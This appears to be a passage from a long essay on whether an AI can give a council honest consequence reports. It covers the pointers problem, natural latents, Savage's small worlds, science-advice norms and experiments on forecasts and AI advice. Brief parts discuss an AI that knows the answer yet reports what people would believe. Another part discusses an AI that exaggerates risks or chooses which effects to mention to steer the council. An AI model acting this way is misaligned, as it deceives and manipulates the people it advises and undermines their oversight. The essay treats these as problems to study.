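John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic objection in the essay *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, and none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks this world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few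 pictures from other worlds show news reports of mass graves and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn only that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures, but Wentworth doubts this would help. People cannot work out all the effects of an action, and their models may be wrong about the effects they do consider. They may also have no concept of some actions, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering.

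Wentworth describes a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI has nothing to report about their happiness. The AI's own model might contain nothing that the person's values refer to, and the AI would make bad predictions if it adopted the person's model instead.

The objection applies directly to reports of expected outcomes. As with H4 in the water example, the AI has to translate each outcome into human concepts before it can score it, so the formula for expected utility becomes:

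EU(a) = Σ p(h) × u( c(a, h) )

Here c(a, h) is what would happen under hypothesis h if people chose option a, translated into concepts they have. People need not understand the hypotheses themselves, but c appears in every term of the sum, so even a report of one number depends on that translation.

Christiano's argument depends on the same map. The consequences that people understand include being safe and being free to think, which are facts about the world that no camera can fully establish. Christiano and Wentworth differ over which failures are central. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on cases like the diamond, where anyone who knew the facts would agree on the answer, and set borderline cases aside. Wentworth sees the main difficulty as defining what it means for something in the world to correspond to a human concept. The happiness of a stranger on another continent seems to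 fall between the diamond and the ghosts.

An advanced AI will probably understand what people mean by "happy", but this does not guarantee an honest report, because a human simulator would need the same understanding to predict what people would believe.

Another reply is that people already know how to cope when something they value turns out not to exist. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may come to care about honouring the memory of the dead. An AI could learn how people would want their values to change in such cases. This seems sensible in the ghost case, but the AI would have to tell a change that people would approve of from one that somebody has talked them into, as in the paperclip example.

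### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth thinks some human concepts are less hopeless than "ghost". Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the world, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even a very alien AI would have reason to notice the pattern. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a person and a neural network could expect the same observations and still have completely different internal concepts. It argues that this is unlikely, partly because researchers who look inside today's networks find some recognisable structure.

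*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a match is guaranteed under three conditions. Suppose a person and an AI both want to predict this week's patient records at two distant hospitals, and the person has the concept of a flu epidemic. First, the person and the AI must give the same probabilities to what the records will contain. Second, each side's latent variables must explain the whole connection between the hospitals. For the person, this means that once they know whether there is an epidemic, one hospital's records don't help them predict the other's. Third, either hospital's records must be enough on their own to show whether there is an epidemic.

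If all this holds, the AI's latent variables contain enough information to determine whether there is an epidemic, however alien those variables are. The proof rests on the idea that any information the two hospitals' records share must be part of the AI's explanation of how the records are connected. Each set of records reveals whether there is an epidemic, so the AI's explanation must contain that information too.

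Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker requirement would guarantee a match with every possible AI. One AI could use the first hospital's complete records as its latent variable, since they trivially explain everything the two hospitals have in common, and another could use the second hospital's. A concept that both AIs can express must therefore be readable from either hospital's records alone.

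The requirements need not hold perfectly. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. The same side will usually come up more often in both batches. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won.

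This supports the use of everyday concepts in consequence reports, at least for things that leave clear traces in many places. Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a gas's temperature, which can be measured from any small part of the gas. But many pairs of observations have no such shared feature, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. In the diamond example, two cameras would both show whether something looks like a diamond, but neither could distinguish a real one from a perfect fake. The theorem could therefore guarantee a shared concept of "looks like a diamond", but not of "diamond".

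The proof does not cover small disagreements about what the person and the AI will observe, though there are partial workarounds. This could be a serious limitation in practice, because people consult an AI when they expect it to predict better than they can.

Even a guaranteed match would mean only that the AI's model contains the answer. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues implies that the AI might still not report it.

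## Whether choosing the options and outcomes already simplifies the world

Even an AI that honestly translates its hypotheses into outcomes needs a list of those outcomes, and an effect missing from the list gets no score. Decision theorists encountered this problem long before it concerned AI, when they asked how far a person can simplify a decision without changing the best choice.

### Savage's small worlds

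In an example from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; revised from the 1954 edition), a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl and risk the other five, break it into a saucer and have a saucer to wash, or throw it away. Three options and two possible states of the egg make six outcomes, and the cook can score them all.

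Savage called such a manageable description a small world. Each of its outcomes leaves something open. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) adds to the omelet example a guest who can taste whether eggs are fresh. The outcome "a six-egg omelet" is then a gamble between a superb dish and an ordinary one. Savage contrasted small worlds with a grand world, a description that leaves out nothing the person cares about. In the grand world, every outcome of a small world is itself an option with uncertain results. The outcome's score in the small world therefore has to be an average over everything the small world leaves open.

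Savage's axioms are rules of consistent preference. Anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, so an observer can work out the person's probabilities from their choices. Savage worried that choices in a small world could obey all the axioms and still give the wrong probabilities.

Suppose a town is choosing between bets that pay in water purification tablets. A tablet is worth 3 points in a dry summer and 1 point in a wet one, and the town's credence in a dry summer is 25%. A bet that pays ten tablets if the summer is dry is worth 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, and a bet that pays ten tablets if it is wet is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, so the town has no preference between them. An observer who assumed that a tablet always has the same value would conclude that the town considers a dry summer 50% likely. Observing more bets in tablets would not reveal the error, because all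 the town's choices fit a credence of 50% and a fixed value of 1.5 points per tablet.

The mistake does not arise if the prizes are worth the same whether or not the event happens. Lotteries usually meet this condition because, as Savage notes, people rarely care which numbers come up unless they or someone they know has a ticket. He wanted a simple general test for whether the condition holds but did not have one.

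An outcome such as "fewer hospital admissions" can mislead a council in the same way. Admissions might fall because people are healthier or because the treatment makes them too listless to see a doctor. A council that gives this outcome a single score assumes that the cases in which admissions fall are alike in everything else it cares about.

### Three responses to the problem

Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. A small world is one where people can consider the possible consequences of their actions before choosing, instead of having to deal with each problem as it arises, as they do in a large world.

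The axioms require people's choices to be consistent, but not necessarily accurate. In Binmore's account, Savage expected people to do the hard work before applying the axioms. They should imagine what they would believe after each possible discovery, then revise their present gut feelings until the two are consistent. They can do this only if they know what the possible discoveries are. Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use flat geometry for the whole earth, when it is accurate only over small areas.

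A very capable AI could consider far more possible discoveries than people can. The water decision might then be a small world for the AI but a large one for the council. That would improve the report's credences but not its scores, because the scores come from the council. Its members can use imaginary cases to test how they feel about illness and cost, but they can't do this for something they cannot imagine.

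Shafer goes further, arguing that people construct small worlds and that calculating expected utility is only a way of arguing by analogy. The calculation compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, where the rules fix everything that can happen. Sometimes the comparison is convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. On this view, the new treatment's score of +2 rests on an analogy that the council may reject if a water supply seems too unlike a game of chance.

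Joyce's response is more optimistic. His work on partition invariance showed that an option's value stays the same when possibilities are grouped correctly. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes his approach to the small-worlds problem as refining the decision. Someone who suspects that an omitted detail matters can split an outcome into finer ones, score them, and see whether the choice changes. The simpler choice is reasonable if there is good reason to think that more splitting would not reverse it.

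Refining the outcomes works well for the cook, who can easily imagine a stale omelet. When the hypotheses are illegible to people, the AI can still divide an outcome into finer ones, but it has to learn from people how good or bad each one is, and they cannot tell it until they understand those finer outcomes.

Leaving out an outcome makes the scores wrong, while leaving out an option can hide the best choice even when the scores are correct. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 points depending on the weather, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. Those scores are correct, but the list leaves out the best choice, a country road worth 6 in any weather, which the driver discovers later.

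### A harm that nobody has a word for

Suppose that under H3, the new water treatment also affects people in a way they have no word or concept for. If they came to understand it, they would score it −30. The AI's credences are unchanged, and the old treatment still scores 0 under every hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Score in the report | Score including the unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
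| H1 | 0.4 | +10 | +10 |
| H2 | 0.3 | +10 | +10 |
| H3 | 0.2 | −5 | −35 |
| H4 | 0.1 | −40 | −40 |
| Expected score | | +2 | −4 |

The true expected score is 4 + 3 − 7 − 4 = −4, so the council should keep the old treatment. A smaller harm would also have changed the right choice if it were worse than −10, because a 20% chance of losing 10 points cancels the reported advantage of 2.

The reported values of information are wrong too:

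| What a test would show | Value in the report | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Which hypothesis is true | 5 | 7 |
| Whether H4 is true | 4 | 0 |
| Whether H3 is true | 1 | 3 |

The test for H4 loses its value because ruling out H4 no longer makes the new treatment better than the old one. The other three hypotheses contribute 4 + 3 − 7 = 0, so the two treatments tie. A pilot study that revealed the true hypothesis at a loss of 6 points would be worth running, but it would appear not to be.

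The true value of 0 applies to a council that knows about the harm and would keep the old treatment anyway. A council that believed the report would still benefit from the test for H4. Without the test, it would adopt the new treatment, at a true expected score of −4. With the test, it would still adopt the treatment if H3 were true but not if H4 were true, which would raise the true expected score to 0.

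The council could not detect the mistake from the report, however the AI regrouped the hypotheses. The AI's predictions about hospital admissions could be perfectly calibrated. Over many decisions, the council's recorded losses would match the predicted ones, because it would record only the outcomes on its list. Even if the AI knew exactly what happens under H3 and answered every question correctly, the mistake would go unnoticed unless someone asked about effects outside the list.

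### What theories of growing awareness can say

Economists have studied how people should choose when they may later become aware of new possibilities. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, identify conditions under which a choice that is best in a small world remains best once the person is aware of everything relevant. The first condition is that the total score has the form

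u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

Here u₁ is the score of everything on the person's list, u₂ is the score of everything else, and k is a constant that determines how the two scores interact. Both 1 + k × u₁ and 1 + k × u₂ must be positive, which ensures that unlisted events cannot turn a listed benefit into a harm. The second condition is that the listed and unlisted facts are statistically independent. If k is 0, the first condition is enough.

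The water example fails the first condition, which is that the unlisted score u₂ may depend on unlisted facts and choices but not on the council's choice. The harm under H3 occurs only if the council adopts the new treatment. If the same harm occurred under H3 whichever treatment the city used, the new treatment would have an expected score of −4 and the old one −6. Both reported scores would be wrong, but the new treatment would still score 2 higher, and the council would make the right choice.

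The second condition matters when unlisted facts change how much is at stake. Suppose a drought would double all the scores. If a drought is equally likely under every hypothesis, the new treatment still has the highest expected score. But if a drought happens only under H4, the disaster under H4 scores −80 instead of −40, and the new treatment's expected score drops to −2.

People cannot check these conditions, because doing so requires knowing the unlisted facts. An AI that knows them might be able to. If an effect missing from the council's list simply adds to the other scores, the AI could tell the council that the effect would be the same under both treatments, without explaining it or deciding how bad it is. This would be a useful addition to a consequence report. It would not help when the effect differs between the treatments, because the AI would then need a score for it.

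Grant and Quiggin also observe that formal analysis can be more limited than rougher ways of deciding. A rule of thumb may loosely reflect many considerations, but a calculation needs a probability for every case, so in practice it can cover only a few. A council member with a vague distrust of new chemicals might therefore be responding to something the AI's calculation leaves out, although the distrust could also be baseless.

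Other theories describe what to do after a discovery. In a 2013 model by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, people discover new options, outcomes and links between them. Their "reverse Bayesianism" requires the old possibilities to keep their relative probabilities. If the council's AI discovered a fifth hypothesis and gave it a credence of 0.2, the credences in H1 to H4 would fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so H1 would still be twice as likely as H3. The rule does not determine how much credence the new hypothesis deserves or how good or bad its consequences are. The new treatment would lose its advantage if the fifth hypothesis scored below −8.

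Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to changes in awareness of both outcomes and states of the world. He distinguishes an incomplete list from one that is too coarse. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant on an island might fail to think of a tsunami, or might think of one without considering which direction it could come from. Dietrich proves that people who satisfy six axioms revise their probabilities in the proportional way that Karni and Vierø describe. Their utilities for unchanged outcomes may be rescaled, but keep the same order and the same relative gaps.

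This rule applies to H1, H2 and H4 in the water example, because their outcomes have not changed. The outcome under H3 has changed, since what looked like a loss of 5 turned out to include something else, so the theory does not restrict its new score, which could be −35 or +35. Dietrich also discusses radical unawareness, where someone cannot, even in principle, imagine a thing, such as a flavour they have never tasted. People can use a theory of this kind to keep their preferences consistent after they learn about a harm, but the council has to vote before it learns about the harm.

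### Whether advisers can leave values to others

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether scientific advisers can supply the facts and leave the value judgments to others. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared testing a drug for poison with testing belt buckles for defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so scientists need stronger evidence before accepting that the drug is safe.

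Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. One of his reasons was that a scientist cannot know all the consequences of a mistake. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, illustrates this with a faulty belt buckle, which would embarrass someone who wears it to class but could kill a mountain climber.

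An AI with illegible hypotheses cannot use Jeffrey's solution, and a consequence report requires somebody to specify the stakes in advance. Jeffrey did not consider the matter settled even for human scientists. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, point out that his proposal presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that he listed this among the proposal's "great difficulties". Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% is accepting the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure.

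The philosopher Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) by arguing that advisers usually have to fit their beliefs to a standard scale that is coarser than the beliefs themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two such scales. The likelihood scale uses words for ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

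The IPCC often combines a likelihood with a level of confidence. Dethier (2023) discusses its high-confidence statement that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC took the same approach in its next major report.

An adviser whose belief falls between medium and high confidence has to pick one. Steele argues that the evidence alone does not determine which, so the adviser has to guess what policies each answer would lead to and how good or bad the results would be. The likelihood scale creates a similar problem for the council. Suppose the AI gave the new treatment a 64% chance of helping, with the original average scores of +10 if it helps and −16.7 if it harms. The expected score would be 0.4, slightly better than the old treatment. But 64% counts as "about as likely as not" on the scale. If the council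 took this to mean 50%, it would calculate an expected score of −3.3 and keep the old treatment. If the AI rounded up to "likely", the council would adopt the new treatment but be surer of it than the evidence supports.

An AI can avoid this problem by reporting 64%. The list of outcomes is harder to fix because it is also a coarse scale. The AI has to count the unnamed effect of H3 as illness, as a cost, or as nothing, and its credences do not determine which.

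### A defence by hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that advisers can avoid value judgments by weakening their claims until the claims are practically certain, or as well established as the fact that coal burns. If scientists cannot tell whether a chemical causes cancer, they can report a range of possible effects or state what follows from different assumptions. In the extreme case, they can say that they do not know.

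Betz cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge about a quantity. In the lowest, scientists poorly understand what determines it. In the other five, in ascending order, they know whether it will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, its range, the probability of some outcomes, and its full probability distribution. Under the guidance, authors should make only the kind of statement their knowledge supports. Betz admits that the IPCC may not always follow this guidance.

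One objection is that deciding whether an estimate of uncertainty is good enough is itself a value judgment. Betz replies that a complete statement of ignorance needs no further hedging, and that any remaining doubt is the kind that affects every fact people rely on. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims for its audience and so does not avoid the problem.

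Betz allows advisers to say which policy is advisable given certain values, because they are then not endorsing those values. The AI can hedge its consequence report in the same way, by saying that if the council's scores cover everything that matters, the new treatment has an expected score of +2. This statement is true even in the example with the unlisted harm, where the condition is false but nobody on the council has reason to doubt it.

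Harvard and Winsberg distinguish inductive risk, the risk of endorsing a false claim, from representational risk, the risk of describing something in a way that is inadequate for its purpose. A clinical trial that compares the drugs adalimumab and methotrexate but leaves out sulfasalazine is inadequate for a doctor who needs to know about sulfasalazine, even though the trial's design isn't false. Similarly, a council's list of outcomes can be inadequate without containing anything false. Reporting probabilities does not remove this risk, because somebody still has to choose what the probabilities are about.

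### Whether values can be separated from credences

Consequence reports also assume that the council can tell the AI its values. Winsberg argues that in science, telling experts one's values is impossible in practice. In one of his examples, a person who wants to cross a street asks an expert whether there is time before a truck arrives. The answer depends on when the truck will arrive and on how bad a collision would be compared with waiting. The person could ask the expert to err on the side of safety, but the expert would not know by how much. The expert would still not know which brand of speed detector to use if one gives higher readings than another, and a real scientific project involves many such choices.

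According to Winsberg, an adviser's choices express credences and values together, and even the adviser may be unable to separate them. This seems convincing for human experts, who rarely calculate expected utilities. An AI that stored its credences and the council's scores separately would avoid this difficulty at the final step. But its developers, or the AI itself, would already have chosen which data to collect and which differences to model. Those choices could favour some interests over others, and the council could not correct for them by changing its scores.

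Winsberg and Harvard have explored directly involving the people affected by research in choosing its methods. This could help with choosing a pilot study for the water supply, but would help less with deciding how to model H3, a question none of those people could understand.

### Advising for accuracy or for good policy

If separating facts from values is difficult, an adviser needs another principle for choosing what to say. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare three. Under a precision norm, advisers say only what they have a high credence in. Under a policy norm, they say what they expect to have the best consequences for policy. Under an accuracy norm, which Blessenohl and Sarikaya favour, they say what they expect to make the listener's credences most accurate.

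An AI that followed the policy norm could prevent the council from adopting the harmful treatment by exaggerating the risk of ordinary illness. The council would make the choice it would have made with full understanding, but the AI would in effect have chosen for it. Blessenohl and Sarikaya consider such influence unjust, because elected decision makers need a workable way to keep an adviser's moral views out of their decisions, and ignoring scientists is not one. They doubt that disclosure would help, since a politician cannot work out what a scientist would have said with different values. Different scientists' biases would not necessarily cancel out either, and Blessenohl and Sarikaya cite a survey in which 81% of American scientists were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 52% of the public.

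*A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk (2025)* adds that decisions may be skewed if scientists and policy makers both adjust for the same consequences. In the original example, if the AI cautiously reported the new treatment's chance of harm as 40% instead of 30%, the expected score would drop from 2 to about −0.7, and the council would reject the treatment before applying any caution of its own. The paper also argues that scientists are badly placed to frame social decisions and assess all their consequences.

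The accuracy norm gives the AI a reason to mention things that people did not ask about. Blessenohl and Sarikaya consider someone with a snake bite who asks whether the snake is poisonous. The person really wants to know whether it is venomous, so a good adviser answers that question. By the same reasoning, the harm under H3 is relevant even if the council asks only about illness. But the council has no concept of this harm, so it has no credence about it for the AI to improve. The AI could at most make the council more confident that something important is missing from its list.

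Under the norm, advisers may also simplify, and even assert things they do not believe, if this leaves the listener better informed. Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that the norm seems to require lying in some cases. Allowing this looks especially risky for an AI with illegible hypotheses, because people could not check whether a simplification had made their beliefs more accurate.

### Possible repairs

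One repair is to report the results under several decision frames. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) recommends that advisers develop several policy packages for different social goals and state the values behind them without endorsing any. In the original water example, the AI could report +2 for the council's own scores, −3 for the member who counts losses double, and −1 for the member who includes the building works. Members could then see which differences in values affect the vote. If every frame favoured the same option, they would not have to settle those differences.

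However, agreement between frames is reassuring only about things that at least one of them includes. All three of these frames leave out the harm under H3, and including it would lower their scores to −4, −15 and −7. Somebody also has to choose which frames the council sees, because ten kinds of outcome with three possible weights each give 3^10 = 59,049 frames. Winsberg would add that people may not be able to tell which frame matches their values.

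The AI could instead reserve a line in every report for other effects. Betz imagines a frank scientist who lists the known possibilities and adds that there may be others. An AI that knows about the harm could be more specific and tell the council, "There is a 20% chance that the new treatment will have an important effect that is not on your list. The treatment is still the better choice unless you would score that effect below −10." The council could then ask for the test of whether H3 is true, which is worth 3 points by the true scores.

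This is probably the most useful repair, because it would at least reveal that the recommendation depends on something unlisted. But the council would have no basis for deciding whether the effect is worse than −10. If the AI predicted that people would rate the effect at −30, the council would have to trust that the AI had solved the pointers problem, the difficulty of connecting people's values to things in the AI's model.

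The AI would also have to decide which effects are important. Any water treatment changes many things that nobody lists, such as which bacteria live in which pipe. If the AI counted them all, it would report a 100% chance of other effects for both treatments, and the council would learn nothing. If it counted only the effects that people would care about, it would be making a value judgment for them. It should also report the chance of other effects for the old treatment. Otherwise, the new one would look worse only because somebody had asked about its other effects.

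The council could also change the frame by adding options, splitting outcomes or revising its scores, and have the AI recalculate. This would put Joyce's idea of refinement into practice. The AI could speed up the process by looking for the smallest addition to the list that would reverse its recommendation. In the water example, it would soon find the effect under H3.

This would give the AI considerable influence over the result. A complicated decision may have many unlisted effects, some favouring each option, and the AI could steer the council by choosing which to mention first, even if everything it said was true. The council could ask for the strongest additions on both sides, but it would have to trust the AI to find them and judge their strength. It would also need time to learn what a new outcome involves before scoring it. If people are radically unaware of the harm, in Dietrich's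 sense, they could revise the list indefinitely and still be unable to score that harm.

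## Experiments on how people decide with probabilities, consequences or advice

A better report helps the council only if its members use it well. Researchers have tested how people use forecasts by giving them the same information in different forms and comparing what they decide.

### Salting roads with a probability or with advice

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied a decision where anyone can calculate the best choice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes three such experiments in detail. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and either spent $1,000 on salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting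 is the better choice when the chance of freezing is above one in six (about 17%), because the expected penalty then exceeds $1,000. The money was virtual, but students who managed it well won a few real dollars.

The first experiment had 304 students, and LeClerc analysed the decisions of 284. One group saw only the expected temperature. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer program's recommendation on whether to salt. The program applied the 17% rule, so anyone who always followed its advice would have made the best choice every night.

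The table shows how much more the average decision cost than the best possible one, in expected dollars per night. LeClerc used expected costs so that lucky guesses would not count as good decisions. LeClerc doubled the typical error in the temperature forecasts for half of the nights.

| What students saw | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, less accurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
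| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Among the 150 students who saw the accurate forecasts first, both kinds of probability led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone, but the advice did not. Students who saw the probability as days out of 100 also did significantly better than those with advice, while the difference between percentages and advice could have been due to chance. Among the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the form of the forecast made no significant difference.

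Students probably ignored the advice because it often seemed wrong. With the accurate forecasts, the program recommended salting on 42 nights out of 60, and the temperature fell to freezing on only 17 of those 42. On average, students followed the program for three nights before abandoning it. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained to some how the program calculated its advice and to others why following it would save money in the long run. Neither explanation significantly reduced their costs or increased their trust. But on nights close to the 17% threshold, students with plain advice chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students without advice.

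A third experiment, with 178 students, combined advice with probabilities. The average expected cost per night was $1,034 with advice and percentages, $1,054 with advice and days out of 100, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. The experiment had no group with probabilities alone, so it cannot show that the advice added anything, although LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. Students given both still took too many risks. On nights just above the threshold, those with advice and percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 60% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the temperature.

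Someone who ignored every forecast and salted every night would have spent $1,000 a night, less than the average expected cost in any group in the three experiments.

The students with probabilities seem to have had trouble combining them with the costs. Only two of the 155 in the first experiment said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who described a percentage threshold said they salted at about 31% on average. A consequence report would make the comparison for them. On a night with a 20% chance of freezing, it would list a cost of $1,000 for salting and an average cost of $1,200 for leaving the roads alone. The experiments compared probabilities with bare recommendations, and no group received a consequence report, which lies between the two.

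### Warnings that describe damage instead of wind speed

Some weather services now warn people about likely damage as well as wind speed or rainfall. Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, surveyed 1,364 people in New Zealand about an imaginary windstorm. Half read a warning about the storm's impacts and half read one based on wind speed. The impact warning made people more concerned and helped them understand what the storm could do, but it did not increase how much action they intended to take.

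The two warnings in that survey differed only in whether they described impacts. *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) tested advice as well as impacts. In it, 1,121 people in German-speaking Switzerland imagined they were hiking when a thunderstorm warning arrived on their phones. The standard warning gave wind speed, hail size and rainfall. Other versions added impacts such as flash floods and falling trees, advice such as sheltering in a building or car, or both. People then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

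| Warning | "I understand the threats" | "I know how to respond" | "I would stop the hike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.92 | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| With impacts | 4.05 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| With advice | 4.21 | 4.17 | 3.95 |
| With both | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.22 |

Advice improved people's understanding of the warning more than impacts did, and the version with both had the clearest effect on what they intended to do. That effect was small, with the type of warning explaining only about 2% of the variation in how willing people were to stop. The fuller warnings were also longer, and the experiment could not determine whether length alone made the storm seem more serious.

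People who imagine a storm may behave differently from people about to face one. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports an experiment run during real winter winds. A Swiss weather app randomly sent its users either standard warnings or warnings that also described impacts. Each warning linked to a survey about what people were doing in response. Among the 1,426 people who said the warning affected them, the impact text made no detectable difference to what they reported doing (p = 0.963). They reported doing more when the wind was stronger or closer, but these effects were small.

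Weyrich and colleagues suggest that fear drives decisions in a real storm, and that a standard warning already causes enough of it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary fear directly. Both versions of the app's warning included advice, so the fair comparison from the imaginary hike is between the warning with advice alone and the one with advice and impacts. Adding impacts raised the intention to stop from 3.95 to 4.22 on the hike, but had no effect on reported behaviour in the field. This may be partly because the impact text in the app was brief, with phrases such as "traffic delay", and because no very severe wind occurred that winter.

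The field experiment also relied on people's own reports of what they did. It left out anyone who ignored the warning or the survey, and it compared behaviour only among people who considered the warning relevant. If the impact text had persuaded more people that the wind concerned them, this comparison would not have measured that benefit.

Adding probabilities to a warning that describes impacts can make people respond less. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023), an online experiment with 550 UK residents, found that people felt less at risk, trusted the forecast less and were less inclined to act when they learned that a high-impact event was unlikely. That could be sensible or dangerous, but the experiment did not specify what people would lose by acting or failing to act, so there is no correct answer to compare with their intentions. The other warning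 experiments have the same limitation, so they can show that a warning makes people more cautious but not whether the extra caution does more good than harm.

### Recommending an action or describing the situation

An AI can also express the same judgment as an instruction or as a description. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested both with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied the men's race and religion.

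One group of participants had no AI help. The others saw a language model's output, either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. Some of them saw output from a model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

Participants showed no significant bias without AI. When the biased model gave recommendations, the odds of calling the police were higher for African-American men than for white men, by a factor of 1.54 among clinicians and 1.55 among non-experts. For Muslim men, the odds ratios were 1.49 among clinicians and 1.72 among non-experts. When the same model gave flags instead, none of these differences was significant.

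The results for race do not clearly show a difference between flags and recommendations. The clinicians' ratio was 1.12 with flags, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. The evidence is stronger on how far people followed the model. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model suggested it.

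| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

For someone with a 30% chance of calling the police, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise the chance to 54%. The flags had much less influence, which protected people from the biased model but also reduced the effect of the unbiased one. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model. The experiment did not measure whether people made the right decision, so it cannot show whether reducing an AI's influence is worthwhile when the AI is usually right. Adam and colleagues also caution that they stated race and religion openly, and that subtler cues might have revealed biases in people who had no AI help.

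Participants could resist a bad flag because they had read about the call themselves. A council that received the flag "H4 is likely" would have nothing to compare it with. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, points out that such descriptions also involve value judgments.

Later studies do not show a general advantage for descriptions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured patients and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each provider worked without AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, and with both a summary and a recommendation. Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly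 improve their decisions. But the two kinds of help did not differ significantly, so this small experiment cannot establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions. Some providers used the recommendations to check their own decisions, while others worried that the recommendations lacked nuance or would bias them.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared several kinds of AI help in a task where people judged whether a text contained a particular theme. The analysis covered 290 people in the UK. Some had no help, some received a recommendation with or without further information, and some explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. Performance was similar, but it concealed biases in how people answered. The study measured bias with the formula

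c = −½ × [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where H is how often people report a theme that is present, F is how often they report one that is absent, and Z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one person has H = 90% and F = 30%, and another has H = 70% and F = 10%. If half the texts contain the theme, both are right 80% of the time. But c is −0.38 for the first, who says yes too readily, and +0.38 for the second, who says no too readily. If the question were whether a water treatment is harmful, the second person would let through three times as many harmful treatments as the first.

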